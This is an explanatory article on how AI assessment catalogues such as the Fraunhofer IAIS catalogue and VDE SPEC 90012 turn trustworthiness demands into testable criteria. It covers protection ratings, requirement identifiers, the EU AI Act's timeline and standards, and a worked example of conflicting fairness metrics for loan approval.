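# How AI assessment catalogues break risks into testable criteria and combine the results into a judgement

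## What AI assessment catalogues are and what they are for

An AI assessment catalogue is a structured document that lists what to examine in an AI system, against which criteria and with what evidence. Developers use one while building a system, to find weak points and prepare the documentation that customers or authorities will want. Assessors use one to decide whether a finished system deserves trust. The AI Assessment Catalog of the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (IAIS), a German research institute, is about 160 pages long and ends in a reasoned verdict. VDE SPEC 90012, a specification from the German electrical engineering association VDE, ends in letter grades. With either one, an assessor takes a widely accepted demand that can't be measured directly, breaks it into conditions that can be checked, and combines the findings into a judgement.

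### Why "be fair" is not a test

Suppose a company requires its supplier to show that software for screening job applications is fair. Of the 100 men and 100 women who apply, 60 men and 40 women meet the requirements of the job, and the software invites exactly those applicants. One assessor compares the invitation rates for all applicants, finds 60 per cent for men and 40 per cent for women, and calls the software unfair. Another looks only at qualified applicants, finds that all of them were invited, and calls it fair. Both have calculated correctly, but the requirement to be fair does not specify which rate to calculate, which groups to compare or how large a gap to tolerate. Somebody also had to decide which applicants were qualified, and if that decision is based on the company's past hiring, the test may include old prejudice.

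*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), the English edition of the Fraunhofer catalogue, concludes that assessors must choose criteria and thresholds for fairness case by case. Software that inspects car bodies for defects needs different requirements from software that reads CVs. An assessor can leave fairness out if a system neither processes personal data nor significantly affects people.

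Even with an agreed metric, the score a system should reach depends on its use. The BLEU score rates how closely a machine translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. Poretschkin and colleagues report that a 2020 German standardisation roadmap recommends a score of at least 35 for translating social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. The threshold rises with the harm that a bad translation can do.

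It can also be hard to tell whether hiring software has unfairly disadvantaged an applicant. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the EU's AI law, uses hiring as an example of this difficulty, which arises because often nobody can find out why an AI system decided as it did. Conventional software testing does not help much. Testers normally split a program into small units, test each one and aggregate the results. As Poretschkin explains in *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?*, a neural network usually cannot be split this way, so testers have to treat it as a whole, and where the possible inputs are virtually unlimited they struggle to say how much of the range a test has covered. Catalogues partly get around this by having the assessor break down the requirements for the system instead of the program itself.

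### Application, dimension, criterion, measure

An assessor first needs to know what the assessment covers, and Poretschkin and colleagues define this in layers. The innermost layer is the machine-learning model, the mathematical object that training produces. The AI component consists of the model and the steps that prepare its inputs and process its outputs. The embedding is the surrounding software and interfaces that supply the component with data, monitor it and act on its results. The component and its embedding, used in a particular context, make up the **AI application**, which the assessor examines.

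In the hiring example, the model produces a score. The component also converts each CV into a form the model can read and turns the scores into a ranking. The embedding includes the recruiter's screen and the rule that hides everyone below a certain rank. Any of these parts can cause harm. If a programmer has added a rule that discards every CV with a gap of more than a year, it will exclude people who stayed at home that long with small children, however even-handed the model is, and an assessor who tested only the model would not notice.

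The boundary of the AI application also excludes parts of the larger system. In a self-driving car, the application includes the software that checks a pedestrian detector's outputs for consistency, but not the software that plans the route. The Fraunhofer catalogue leaves code quality and hardware security to existing standards, since neither is specific to AI. It also assumes, for simplicity, that an application contains one AI component, and does not cover how several would interact.

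A **dimension** is one of the broad qualities that make up trustworthiness. The Fraunhofer catalogue has six: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. It divides each dimension into risk areas, which group related risks that similar steps can reduce. A dimension identifies a quality to assess but does not itself set criteria that a system could pass or fail.

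A **criterion** is a checkable condition for deciding whether the system has met a goal set for it. For the hiring software, a quantitative criterion might be that the invitation rates of qualified men and qualified women in the test data differ by no more than five percentage points. A qualitative one might be that a recruiter can see and reverse any rejection. The five-point limit is only an illustration, and a developer who proposed it would have to justify it for this use.

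A **measure** is a technical or organisational step that reduces a risk or shows that it is under control. Adding applications from an under-represented group to the training data is a measure. So is a test that compares the invitation rates, because the catalogue's definition includes tests. Keeping measures and criteria apart is useful because a developer may rebalance the training data to improve fairness, but the gap in invitation rates may still be nine points.

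### Assessing the product or assessing its maker

An authority concerned about hiring software could inspect the software or the company that makes it. Poretschkin finds both approaches in IT security. Process testing examines how an organisation develops and operates its systems, on the assumption that good processes lead to good AI applications. Product testing examines one specific application, either by validating what it does or by showing through a structured risk analysis that its makers have dealt with the significant risks.

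ISO/IEC 42001, an international process standard from December 2023, sets out how an organisation should run a management system for AI. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) contrasts this organisational focus with the Fraunhofer catalogue's detailed criteria for the technical and operational properties of a single system. This matters to buyers, since a supplier could hold a management certificate in good faith and still sell a screening tool that passes over qualified women, because nobody had to test the tool for that fault.

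Product testing also has a weakness, because the product can change after the test. Poretschkin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change. In concept drift, the conditions around the system change. For example, applicants might start to write their CVs with chatbots, so the inputs no longer resemble the data on which the model trained. In model drift, the model itself changes because it continues to learn in use. For this reason the Fraunhofer catalogue, though mainly a tool for assessing products, also contains requirements for the processes that accompany a system in operation. Before launch, the assessor mainly judges whether the planned processes would be sufficient, so a positive result rests partly on plans. An assessment during operation has to check whether staff carry out those processes.

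### Where the catalogues came from

The Fraunhofer catalogue's dimensions go back to the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission set up. The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, with seven key requirements, in April 2019, and a self-assessment list in July 2020. The list is a long questionnaire that an organisation can answer about its own system. These texts gave people a shared vocabulary but little that a developer could measure. Fraunhofer IAIS's page about its own catalogue, *AI Assessment Catalog*, describes the general guidelines as often quite abstract, with hardly any concrete requirements for companies.

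Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers working with the institute had already reworked the seven requirements into six dimensions in a 2019 white paper. The full catalogue appeared in German in July 2021 and in English in January 2023. Since the English edition is a translation, it refers to the Commission's draft AI law of April 2021, not the law the EU eventually passed.

VDE SPEC 90012, from April 2022, has a different origin and builds on a 2020 proposal by the AI Ethics Impact Group, an interdisciplinary group of researchers. The group proposed breaking values down into criteria, indicators and measurable quantities, then using these to derive quality levels for AI, modelled on the energy-efficiency classes of household appliances. The MISSION KI standard, which a German national AI initiative published in November 2025, also builds on this idea.

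Poretschkin and colleagues criticise the Impact Group's framework for not analysing the application in technical detail. They also criticise an earlier catalogue for AI cloud services, which the German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) issued in February 2021. It covers robustness, data quality, bias and other topics, but in their view gives no guidance on how to tell whether a specific system meets the requirements. They had a reason to point out these gaps, since they were presenting their own catalogue. Still, the approaches do differ in purpose, because a label helps a buyer who has only a minute, while a technical argument is useful to an assessor who has weeks.

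### What the Fraunhofer authors took from IT security

A catalogue that covers hiring software, medical imaging and car factories cannot sensibly set one acceptable error rate for all of them, because a limit that suits some applications would be too lax or too strict for others. The Fraunhofer catalogue takes its approach to this problem from IT security, where the same general demand, such as resistance to manipulation, has long led to very different technical requirements for different systems.

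They name two models, IT-Grundschutz and the Common Criteria. IT-Grundschutz ("baseline protection") is the BSI's method for securing an organisation's information. Its users estimate how much damage a breach would cause and use that estimate to decide how much protection they need. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. A manufacturer lists the threats to a product and the security objectives that address them, and evaluators test the product against requirements that follow from those objectives. In both models, the analysis of the particular system comes before the requirements.

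Poretschkin and colleagues have the assessor or developer rate the possible damage in each dimension, then analyse the application's risks in context, and only then write objectives and criteria. They compare a handwriting program that suggests how to complete a word with one that verifies signatures on contracts. An error that is a small nuisance in the first program could be costly in the second, so it would make little sense to hold both to the same error rate.

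The analogy with IT security is limited, as the catalogue acknowledges, because AI applications are too varied and change too fast for anyone to draw up a full list of threats or countermeasures. The risks listed in the catalogue are a starting point, and an assessor must still look for others.

A drawback of deriving requirements from a risk analysis is that whoever carries out the analysis has a large say in how strict they are. Two suppliers of hiring software could each obtain a positive result against different limits, and a customer who sees only the results would not know that the limits differed. As a safeguard, developers must explain in writing why each criterion, and each range of acceptable values, suits the application. This is valuable because it lets others challenge those choices, but it does not make the results comparable.

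### What a catalogue counts for under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which the European Commission says include CV-sorting software for recruitment. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for these systems on risk management, data governance, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act states these requirements in general terms and relies on technical standards for the detail.

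Harmonised standards have a special legal effect. According to a European Commission reply published by the European Ombudsman, a standard becomes harmonised when the Commission requests it from a recognised European standards organisation, reviews it favourably and cites it in the Official Journal of the EU. Under Article 40 of the Act, as the Commission restates it in its request for the AI standards, a high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity with the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers.

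No assessment catalogue has been through this procedure. Despite what their titles may suggest, the Fraunhofer catalogue, VDE SPEC 90012 and the MISSION KI standard are not harmonised standards, so passing an assessment under any of them gives no presumption of conformity. Autischer and colleagues, who tried the Fraunhofer catalogue on a facial emotion recognition system, add that it cannot prove compliance on its own because it was completed before the Act had its final form.

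A catalogue can still provide useful evidence. The Act requires technical documentation, and according to Poretschkin and colleagues, their catalogue fully covers four of the points that the draft law listed for this documentation and partly covers a fifth. A supplier who has worked through it will have risk analyses, criteria and test reports to show. But this material doesn't give the supplier a legal presumption of compliance, so the supplier must argue, requirement by requirement, that it satisfies the Act.

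The timetable changed in the summer of 2026. On 24 July the Official Journal of the European Union published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act and postpones the duties for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's research service gives the new dates in European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline it last updated on 21 October 2026:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
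|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement is 16 months for the Annex III uses and 12 months for the Annex I products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. Late standards were one reason for it. In May 2023, the Commission had asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for the standards for high-risk systems. They missed the deadline of April 2025 and a second one in August 2025.

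One harmonised standard now exists, EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management systems for organisations that provide AI systems. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, so part of what Autischer and colleagues reported in January is out of date. The standard is of limited help to a product assessor because it deals with the provider's processes. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for setting up, running and maintaining a quality management system, and EVS, the Estonian standards body, links it mainly to Article 17, which concerns the provider's duties. The contents list of a February draft, DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), includes sections on verifying and validating the AI system, as well as on management responsibilities, suppliers and incident reports.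 But a standard of this type governs how a company organises its testing and does not specify what gap in invitation rates is too large.

European Parliament Research reports that the other standards, including those that makers of hiring software would most like to rely on, were still in development in October 2026. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the way standards bodies write these standards more transparent.

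## From a broad risk to a criterion: the top-down phase

No harmonised standard yet sets a limit for the gap in invitation rates, so whoever assesses hiring software has to work one out. The Fraunhofer catalogue has a procedure for this, which Poretschkin and colleagues call top-down because it starts from broad qualities such as fairness and ends with conditions that an assessor can check. The bottom-up phase that follows goes from measures and test results to a verdict.

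The top-down phase has five steps. The developer or assessor describes the application in an AI profile, rates how much damage a failure could do in each dimension, and analyses the risks in every dimension that still matters after the rating. The fourth step sets objectives, which state when the remaining risk is acceptable, and the fifth sets criteria for telling whether the application meets them.

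### The AI profile

An outside assessor begins with the AI profile, a short description of the application. The profile covers the application's task, its inputs and outputs, the setting where it will run, and people's role in operating or supervising it. It also lists the main components and records whether the AI component keeps learning during use.

The profile must also name settings in which nobody should use the application. For hiring software, one such setting might be deciding whom to dismiss. An employer who used its scores to choose staff for redundancy could not rely on the assessment, because the assessor never analysed the risks of that use.

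The profile can be brief because detailed documentation follows, but writing it may expose problems. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026), a paper on software that matches people to jobs, notes that a catalogue can reveal missing documents and unclear system boundaries. For example, nobody may know whether the rule hiding low-ranked applicants belongs to the supplier's product or to the customer's settings, and it is better to discover this before the detailed documentation is written.

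### Six dimensions and their risk areas

Poretschkin and colleagues adapted their six dimensions from the seven requirements of the EU's expert group. As *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) lists them, the seven cover fairness, transparency, privacy, robust and safe technology, human oversight, accountability, and the well-being of society and the environment. Most of them have a clear counterpart in the catalogue:

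| Dimension and code | Risk areas |
|---|---|
| Fairness (FN) | Fairness (unfair behaviour that the application learns during development); control of dynamics |
| Autonomy and control (AC) | Distribution of tasks between people and the application; information and empowerment of users and affected people |
| Transparency (TR) | Transparency for users and affected people; transparency for experts; auditability; control of dynamics |
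| Reliability (RE) | Reliability in standard cases; robustness; intercepting errors at model level; uncertainty estimation; control of dynamics |
| Safety and security (S) | Functional safety (injury or property damage after a malfunction); integrity and availability; control of dynamics |
| Data protection (DP) | Protection of personal data; protection of business-relevant information; control of dynamics |

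Societal and environmental well-being has no dimension of its own, so an assessor who follows the table has no heading for a system's electricity use. Accountability is covered mainly as auditability, which concerns records and documentation. Poretschkin and colleagues expressly leave out what happens when nobody can say who is responsible for a decision, and whether an application will erode the skills of the people who work with it.

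Two risks that look alike can belong to different risk areas because they call for different measures. For example, a program that looks for cataracts in close-up photographs of eyes might produce a wrong diagnosis if it is given a slightly noisy photograph of an eye or a photograph of a knee. The developer would train the program to process the noisy photograph, which is a matter of robustness, and build in a check to detect and reject the knee, which falls under intercepting errors at model level.

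A catalogue arranged by risk is less convenient for the people who build the system. In *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI*, Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues (2023) call the Fraunhofer catalogue the most comprehensive guideline they know of, but find that its size can make it cumbersome. A developer who wants to check every requirement for the training data has to look through all six dimensions. Brajovic and colleagues instead propose four documentation cards that follow the order of the work, from defining the use case through data and model to operation. The catalogue's order is still better for an assessor who wants to know what harm a requirement is supposed to prevent.

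Five of the six dimensions have a risk area for control of dynamics, because an application can meet its criteria at launch and fail them a year later. Sometimes the inputs change, as when face recognition systems built before the COVID-19 pandemic had to deal with masks. Sometimes the application stays the same but the requirements change, as when a new law forbids insurers to charge men and women different premiums. Attackers learn new methods, which affects security, and newly available data may allow somebody to identify people in a previously anonymous data set.

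These changes need different kinds of monitoring, so it makes sense to consider each dimension separately. The criteria in these areas typically state how often to check the application and how large a deviation should trigger a correction. For a system that detects road users, the catalogue suggests that a yearly check might be enough to show whether it recognises new types of road user, such as e-scooter riders.

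Autonomy and control is the only dimension without its own area for changes during operation, though its requirements for human supervision refer to the monitoring in the other dimensions. This is a weakness because users' behaviour changes too. Poretschkin and colleagues warn that people who overestimate an application may stop supervising it properly, so that it runs with more autonomy than intended. For example, a recruiter who checked every rejection in the first month may check hardly any by the sixth.

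### The protection requirement as a filter

Few applications pose serious risks in all six dimensions. The assessor or developer therefore gives each dimension a protection requirement of low, medium or high, based on the damage a failure could cause. A dimension rated low needs no further assessment, but the assessor must examine every risk area of a dimension rated medium or high. A high rating may call for special attention, and the difference between medium and high matters again when the assessor judges the remaining risks.

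For fairness, the rating depends on what the output does to people's rights:

| Rating | When it applies | Examples in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| High | The application controls access to essential services or activities, or its decisions have wide-ranging effects on personal rights | Granting visas, admission to schools and universities, automated lending, choice of medical treatment |
| Medium | The output relates to a person, but is not sensitive and has no significant effect on that person's rights | Suggesting who appears in a social media photo, estimating age from a photo, speech recognition |
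| Low | The application processes no personal data that reveals traits such as age, gender or ethnic origin, and its output does not affect anyone's options or rights | Personalised advertising, predicting machine failures |

A program that estimates age from a photo deals directly with a legally protected characteristic, but the catalogue gives it only a medium rating, on the assumption that little depends on the estimate. If a lender used the estimate to turn down older customers, the rating would have to rise. Hiring software is not among the table's examples, but it fits the description of a high rating, and Poretschkin and colleagues name the selection of job applicants as a use where fairness is particularly relevant.

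Personalised advertising is an odd example of a low rating. Many advertisers target people by age or gender, which are data that the description rules out. A system that selects who sees a job advertisement can also affect people's options. An assessor would do better to follow the description than the example.

The same application can receive different ratings on different dimensions. The catalogue rates a customised route planner low for autonomy and control because it hardly restricts what its user can do. It gives a poor route planner as an example of a medium rating for reliability, because such a planner wastes time and energy. Hiring software needs a high rating for data protection regardless of its effect on fairness, because the catalogue classes job application documents as particularly sensitive data.

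The scales also differ. An application that could at worst cause medium financial damage rates low for safety and security but medium for reliability. Assessors therefore cannot assume that equal ratings across dimensions mean equal damage.

Poretschkin and colleagues give two reasons why reliability can never receive a low rating. First, a low rating would mean that wrong outputs cause almost no damage, not even lost earnings or harm to a reputation. They argue that the operator could then just as well use a program that produces random outputs, and there would be no point in assessing the application. Second, the remaining dimensions presuppose an application that works to some degree. For example, an assessor learns little from finding that hiring software treats men and women alike if it picks applicants at random.

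The filter has one exception. If the developer uses a detector at model level to catch inputs that the application cannot handle, the assessor has to examine functional safety even when safety and security has a low rating. This is because the functional safety area contains the requirements for what happens when the detector raises an alarm, such as a switch to manual control.

The filter saves a great deal of pointless work, such as documenting how a program that predicts machine failures treats religious minorities. But a mistaken low rating removes every risk area in the dimension, including control of dynamics, before anybody has analysed the risks. Suppose that a factory's managers start using the failure predictions to compare the workers on different shifts. The program now affects people, but no one is responsible for noticing that its low rating for fairness no longer holds. To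 guard against such mistakes, the catalogue requires whoever gives the rating to explain in writing, and in detail, why the description of that level fits.

### From risk to objective to criterion

In each remaining risk area, the developer or assessor identifies what could go wrong in this application. For fairness, the catalogue supplies a starting list from Germany's General Equal Treatment Act, which covers nationality or ethnic origin, gender, religion or ideology, disability, age and sexual identity. The developer or assessor may need to add other groups. For example, hiring software that discards CVs with gaps would disadvantage parents who took time off to look after children.

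The risk analysis must also separate acceptable unequal treatment from unacceptable unequal treatment. Poretschkin and colleagues give an example from insurance: a premium could appropriately depend on the customer's age when taking out the policy, since age may correlate with the expected cost, but a car insurance premium that depends on gender is undesirable. Somebody has to make this legal and moral decision before a statistician can measure unfair treatment.

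An objective states the conditions under which the risk that remains in an area is acceptable. Where possible, it should also outline how to get there. A criterion then makes the objective checkable. The hiring software can show how one leads to the other. Its screen hides all applicants below a certain rank, which is a matter for the autonomy and control dimension:

| Step | Possible entry for the hiring software |
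|---|---|
| AI profile | The application ranks applicants, and recruiters decide whom to invite |
| Protection requirement | High, because the application limits what recruiters can see and do |
| Risk analysis | Recruiters cannot correct the rejection of an applicant whom they never see |
| Objective | A recruiter remains responsible for every rejection |
| Criterion | No rejection goes out before a recruiter has confirmed it, and recruiters can open every application, including the hidden ones |

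The entries in the table are invented, but the catalogue provides a scale for writing such a criterion. The scale has four levels of autonomy, from pure assistance to an application that acts entirely without people. The example criterion corresponds to "human-in-the-loop", the level at which an application cannot complete any task without human operation or confirmation. Besides naming the level, the developer must explain what it means in practice and why it is appropriate.

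Even then, a recruiter with 400 applications and ten minutes could confirm all the rejections with one click. The software would meet the criterion, but the risk would be nearly as large as before. A careful author would therefore also specify how recruiters must check the ranking. The catalogue lists this among the points to settle under this criterion.

Poretschkin and colleagues prefer quantitative criteria where the objective allows them. A quantitative criterion needs a metric and a **target interval**, the range in which the metric must lie. In data protection, for instance, the metric might be the size of the smallest group of people whom an attacker could not tell apart in the anonymised data, and the target interval might be 20 or more. Many objectives have no obvious metric. To assess whether an explanation is clear, for example, the catalogue proposes asking test users who are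 as qualified as the real users.

Poretschkin and colleagues acknowledge that translating an objective such as "customer satisfaction" into a number always loses something. For reliability, they recommend using as many different performance metrics as possible, so that developers do not tune the system to one measure and neglect everything else.

### Why the catalogue sets no thresholds

The catalogue names dozens of metrics but prescribes no target interval for any of them. It gave none for the facial emotion recognition system that Autischer and colleagues assessed, and gives none for hiring software. This may seem strange, because *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) describes making quality requirements operational as a significant focus of the catalogue, and target numbers are the most operational part.

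Poretschkin and colleagues defend this choice by comparing word completion with signature checking. If each program were wrong one time in twenty, someone writing a note would ignore the silly suggestions and carry on, but a company that accepted one forged signature in twenty would be in serious trouble. No single error limit would suit both programs.

The two programs may need different metrics. When a signature checker rejects a genuine signature, the customer has to sign again, but when it accepts a forgery, somebody may lose a house. A single error rate would count these mistakes equally, which might not matter for the writing aid.

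*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), a paper that argues for independent certification, requires an assurance framework to produce standardised, comparable results, so that consumers, governments and business customers can rank systems by trustworthiness. The Fraunhofer procedure cannot produce such a ranking, because each supplier may have met a different limit and gets no credit for choosing a stricter one.

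Suppliers may also be tempted to set lenient limits. For example, a supplier who suspects that the gap in invitation rates is nine points has a reason to set the limit at ten. In principle, the procedure guards against this because developers set the criteria before they collect the evidence. But developers can also use the catalogue to document a system they have already built and tested, in which case they know the score before they choose the limit.

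The main safeguard is the written justification that the catalogue demands. For fairness, the developer must justify in detail why the definition, metric and target interval fit the objective. A developer who ignores all the fairness definitions listed in the catalogue must justify that too. For reliability, the justification must take account of how critical the task is. An expert who reviews the documentation judges whether it is plausible, complete and appropriate. The supplier with the ten-point limit could not justify it to that expert by saying that the system achieves it, and would have to explain why a gap of this size is acceptable for the people who lose out.

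This is a real constraint, but its strength depends on the assessor. One who knows little about recruitment, or who hopes for more work from the same supplier, may accept a weak argument. Justifying every choice also produces a lot of paperwork. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* reports that the catalogue was effective in organising assessments but that the process was documentation-heavy.

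Recommended limits for narrow uses could restore some of the lost comparability without a universal limit. The recommended BLEU scores for translating social media posts and medical letters are limits of this kind. A body with enough knowledge of recruitment could recommend a limit for hiring software, and a developer could adopt it as the target interval and cite the recommendation in the justification. Customers could then compare two hiring products, though still not a hiring product with a translation program. Until such recommendations exist for a given use, the catalogue's approach seems more honest than a universal limit, which would only look objective.

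### Tracing a requirement back to its risk

With so many documents in play, an assessor needs to be able to find out why a particular requirement exists. The catalogue gives each requirement an identifier for this purpose. FN-R-CD-CR-01, for example, breaks down as follows:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| FN | The fairness dimension |
| R | A risk area within it |
| CD | The risk area control of dynamics |
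| CR | A criterion |
| 01 | The first criterion in this risk area |

This criterion concerns keeping the application's outputs fair during operation. To find the risk behind it, the assessor replaces CR with RI, the code for risk analysis and objectives, to get FN-R-CD-RI-01. There the developer has recorded whether the application continues to learn in use and how that could affect its fairness. One level further up is FN-P, the protection requirement analysis, which explains why fairness was relevant. If an operator wants to stop the regular fairness checks to save money, its staff can use these codes to find the risk they would leave uncontrolled.

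The final number in an identifier is only a count, so it does not link a criterion to a measure. For example, FN-R-CD-ME-02 implements FN-R-CD-CR-01, while ME-01 belongs to the second criterion, so readers have to rely on the cross-references in the text. The English edition also mistakenly uses DP-R-BI-ME-08 for two measures, one on training with distributed data and the other on storing and deleting data.

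A requirement with an identifier can still be ambiguous. Under FN-R-CD-CR-01, the developer has to define "intervals" for assessing fairness, which sounds like target intervals. But under FN-R-CD-ME-02, the operator checks the outputs at those intervals, so the word seems to mean how often the checks happen. The target intervals come from another criterion, FN-R-FN-CR-01, under which the developer must first decide what a fair output is and how to measure it.

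## Fairness broken down into metrics and target ranges

Under the catalogue's fairness chapter, the developer defines a fair output in a series of written decisions. The developer identifies the groups that might lose out, states which differences in treatment are justified, chooses a formal definition of fairness and a metric, and sets a target interval. A second criterion covers the training data. Automated lending is a convenient example because it has a high protection requirement and a bank can count how many borrowers repay.

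### Deciding whom to compare

Under FN-R-FN-RI-01, the developer lists the groups that the application could disadvantage. An application can disadvantage people even when it does not distribute a benefit. Poretschkin and colleagues mention voice control that fails with some accents and face recognition that makes more mistakes with some skin colours. A bank that takes loan applications by telephone would have to check whose speech its software recognises correctly as well as who gets a loan.

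Checking fairness one characteristic at a time can miss unequal treatment of smaller groups. Suppose a bank approves 90 of 100 younger men, 60 of 100 older men, 60 of 100 younger women and 90 of 100 older women. The approval rate is 75 per cent for men, for women, for younger applicants and for older applicants, but older men and younger women do much worse than everyone else. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to get a particular result (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*).

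The catalogue asks the developer to define combinations of characteristics as well as single ones. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and many apply to too few people to estimate a rate reliably. With 100 people in each of two groups and approval rates of about 75 per cent, the margin of error on the gap is about 12 percentage points, so a test of that size could not show that a bank keeps the gap within a five-point limit.

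Under FN-R-FN-RI-02, the developer then records what fairness means for this application and which differences in treatment are acceptable. A bank can reasonably treat applicants with heavy debts differently from those with none. Income is harder to judge, because a group may earn less partly as a result of discrimination by employers.

If the bank regards income as a legitimate reason for different approval rates, it can compare approval rates only among people with similar incomes. Grazioso and colleagues call such a feature a control variable, and point out that deciding which features are legitimate is a normative choice. A badly chosen control variable can hide a gap. If two ethnic groups live in different districts and the bank compares only applicants with the same postcode, most of the gap may disappear from its results even though it still rejects the same people.

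The resulting objective is to prevent or eliminate unwanted and unjustified disadvantages for the listed groups. To test whether this objective is met, the developer needs to define it formally.

### Three definitions of a fair output

The catalogue lists 19 possible definitions in an appendix. Most compare a statistic between groups, and the developer can use the size of the difference as a metric. Three of the best known are demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity. In the formulas below, $\hat{Y}=1$ means that the model approves the loan, $Y=1$ means that the applicant would repay it, and $A$ is the applicant's group, either $a$ or $b$.

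Demographic parity requires the model to approve the same share of each group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

Equalised odds compares people who would behave in the same way. Applicants who would repay must have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so must applicants who would not:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=b) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

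Predictive parity looks only at approved applicants and requires the same share of them to repay in each group:

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=b)$$

Grazioso and colleagues sort fairness metrics by the criterion behind them. Demographic parity falls under independence, equalised odds under separation and predictive parity under sufficiency. Full sufficiency also requires that rejected loan applicants would have been equally likely to repay, whichever group they belong to.

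All three definitions concern **group fairness**, which compares statistics between groups. **Individual fairness** requires similar treatment for similar people. A bank that allocated loans by lottery would satisfy demographic parity and equalised odds on average, but two applicants with identical finances could get opposite answers. Individual fairness is difficult to apply because somebody must first decide what makes two applicants similar. Grazioso and colleagues trace this problem to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who observed that the rule to treat like cases alike is empty until someone specifies which similarities matter.

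Group metrics also cannot explain a single decision, as *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) points out. A rejected applicant who learns that the bank approves fewer people from her group still doesn't know whether she was rejected because of her origin. An auditor can investigate this by changing a single detail and running the case again. For software that extracts skills from job interviews, *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* proposes swapping gendered expressions in the transcripts for their counterparts.

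### One loan model, several verdicts

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people apply for loans. In the first group 80 per cent would repay, and in the second 60 per cent. In both groups a model approves 90 per cent of those who would repay and 30 per cent of those who would not.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Would repay, and approved | 720 | 540 |
| Would not repay, but approved | 60 | 120 |
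| Approved in total | 780 | 660 |

The developer has set a limit of five percentage points for the gap between the groups:

| Definition | First group | Second group | Gap in points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds, applicants who would repay | 90% approved | 90% approved | 0 | Pass |
| Equalised odds, applicants who would not | 30% approved | 30% approved | 0 | Pass |
| Demographic parity | 78% approved | 66% approved | 12 | Fail |
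| Predictive parity | 92.3% of approved repay | 81.8% of approved repay | 10.5 | Fail |

The model meets equalised odds exactly and fails the other two definitions by a wide margin. A developer who wanted the model to pass a second definition could use overall accuracy equality, which is also listed in the catalogue's appendix. The model makes the right decision for 86 per cent of the first group and 82 per cent of the second, a gap of only four percentage points.

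The result also depends on how the developer compares two rates. Dividing 66 by 78 gives an approval ratio of 0.85, which passes the American four-fifths rule. Under this rule, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a selection rate below 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate generally counts as a sign of adverse impact. Raghavan and Kim, in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*, give the example of a practice that fails the rule because 67 per cent of Black applicants and 90 per cent of white applicants receive a benefit, a ratio of 74 per cent.

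Raghavan and Kim note that many people who develop fairness methods use this ratio to measure compliance with anti-discrimination law. But the rule concerns the selection of employees, so a bank, especially a European one, could not rely on it for loans. Its future in the United States is also uncertain. According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a federal agency, plans to rescind its part of the guidelines that contain the rule. The agency's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

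A ratio can also be stricter than a difference. If a bank approved 4 per cent of one group and 2 per cent of another, the gap of two points would be within the limit of five, but the ratio of 0.5 would fail the four-fifths rule. A developer therefore has to justify the form of the metric as well as its target interval.

All these figures treat a loan decision as a yes or no, as do the definitions in the catalogue's appendix. Poretschkin and colleagues say developers can extend these definitions to decisions with more than two outcomes. Grazioso and colleagues warn that reducing such decisions to yes or no can hide differences, and they propose metrics that compare all the possible outcomes, such as different credit tiers. For example, if a bank approved 78 per cent of both groups but charged most borrowers in the second group twice as much interest, comparing approval rates would not show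 the difference.

### Why no model can satisfy every definition

A better model would not necessarily remove the conflict, because its source is the difference in repayment rates. The share of a group that would repay is its **base rate**, $p$. A model that approves 90 per cent of those who would repay and 30 per cent of the rest approves this share of a group:

$$0.9p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.6p$$

If a model approves 90 per cent of good risks and 30 per cent of bad risks in both groups, base rates of 80 and 60 per cent lead to approval rates of 78 and 66 per cent. As long as a model meets equalised odds and approves good risks more often than bad ones, the group with the higher base rate has the higher approval rate. The two approval rates would be equal only if the model approved good and bad risks equally often, which would make it useless to the bank.

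Predictive parity conflicts with equalised odds for a related reason. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connects the two in one equation. In the loan example, $PPV$ is the share of approved applicants who repay, $FPR$ is the share of bad risks whom the model approves, and $FNR$ is the share of good risks whom it rejects:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$$

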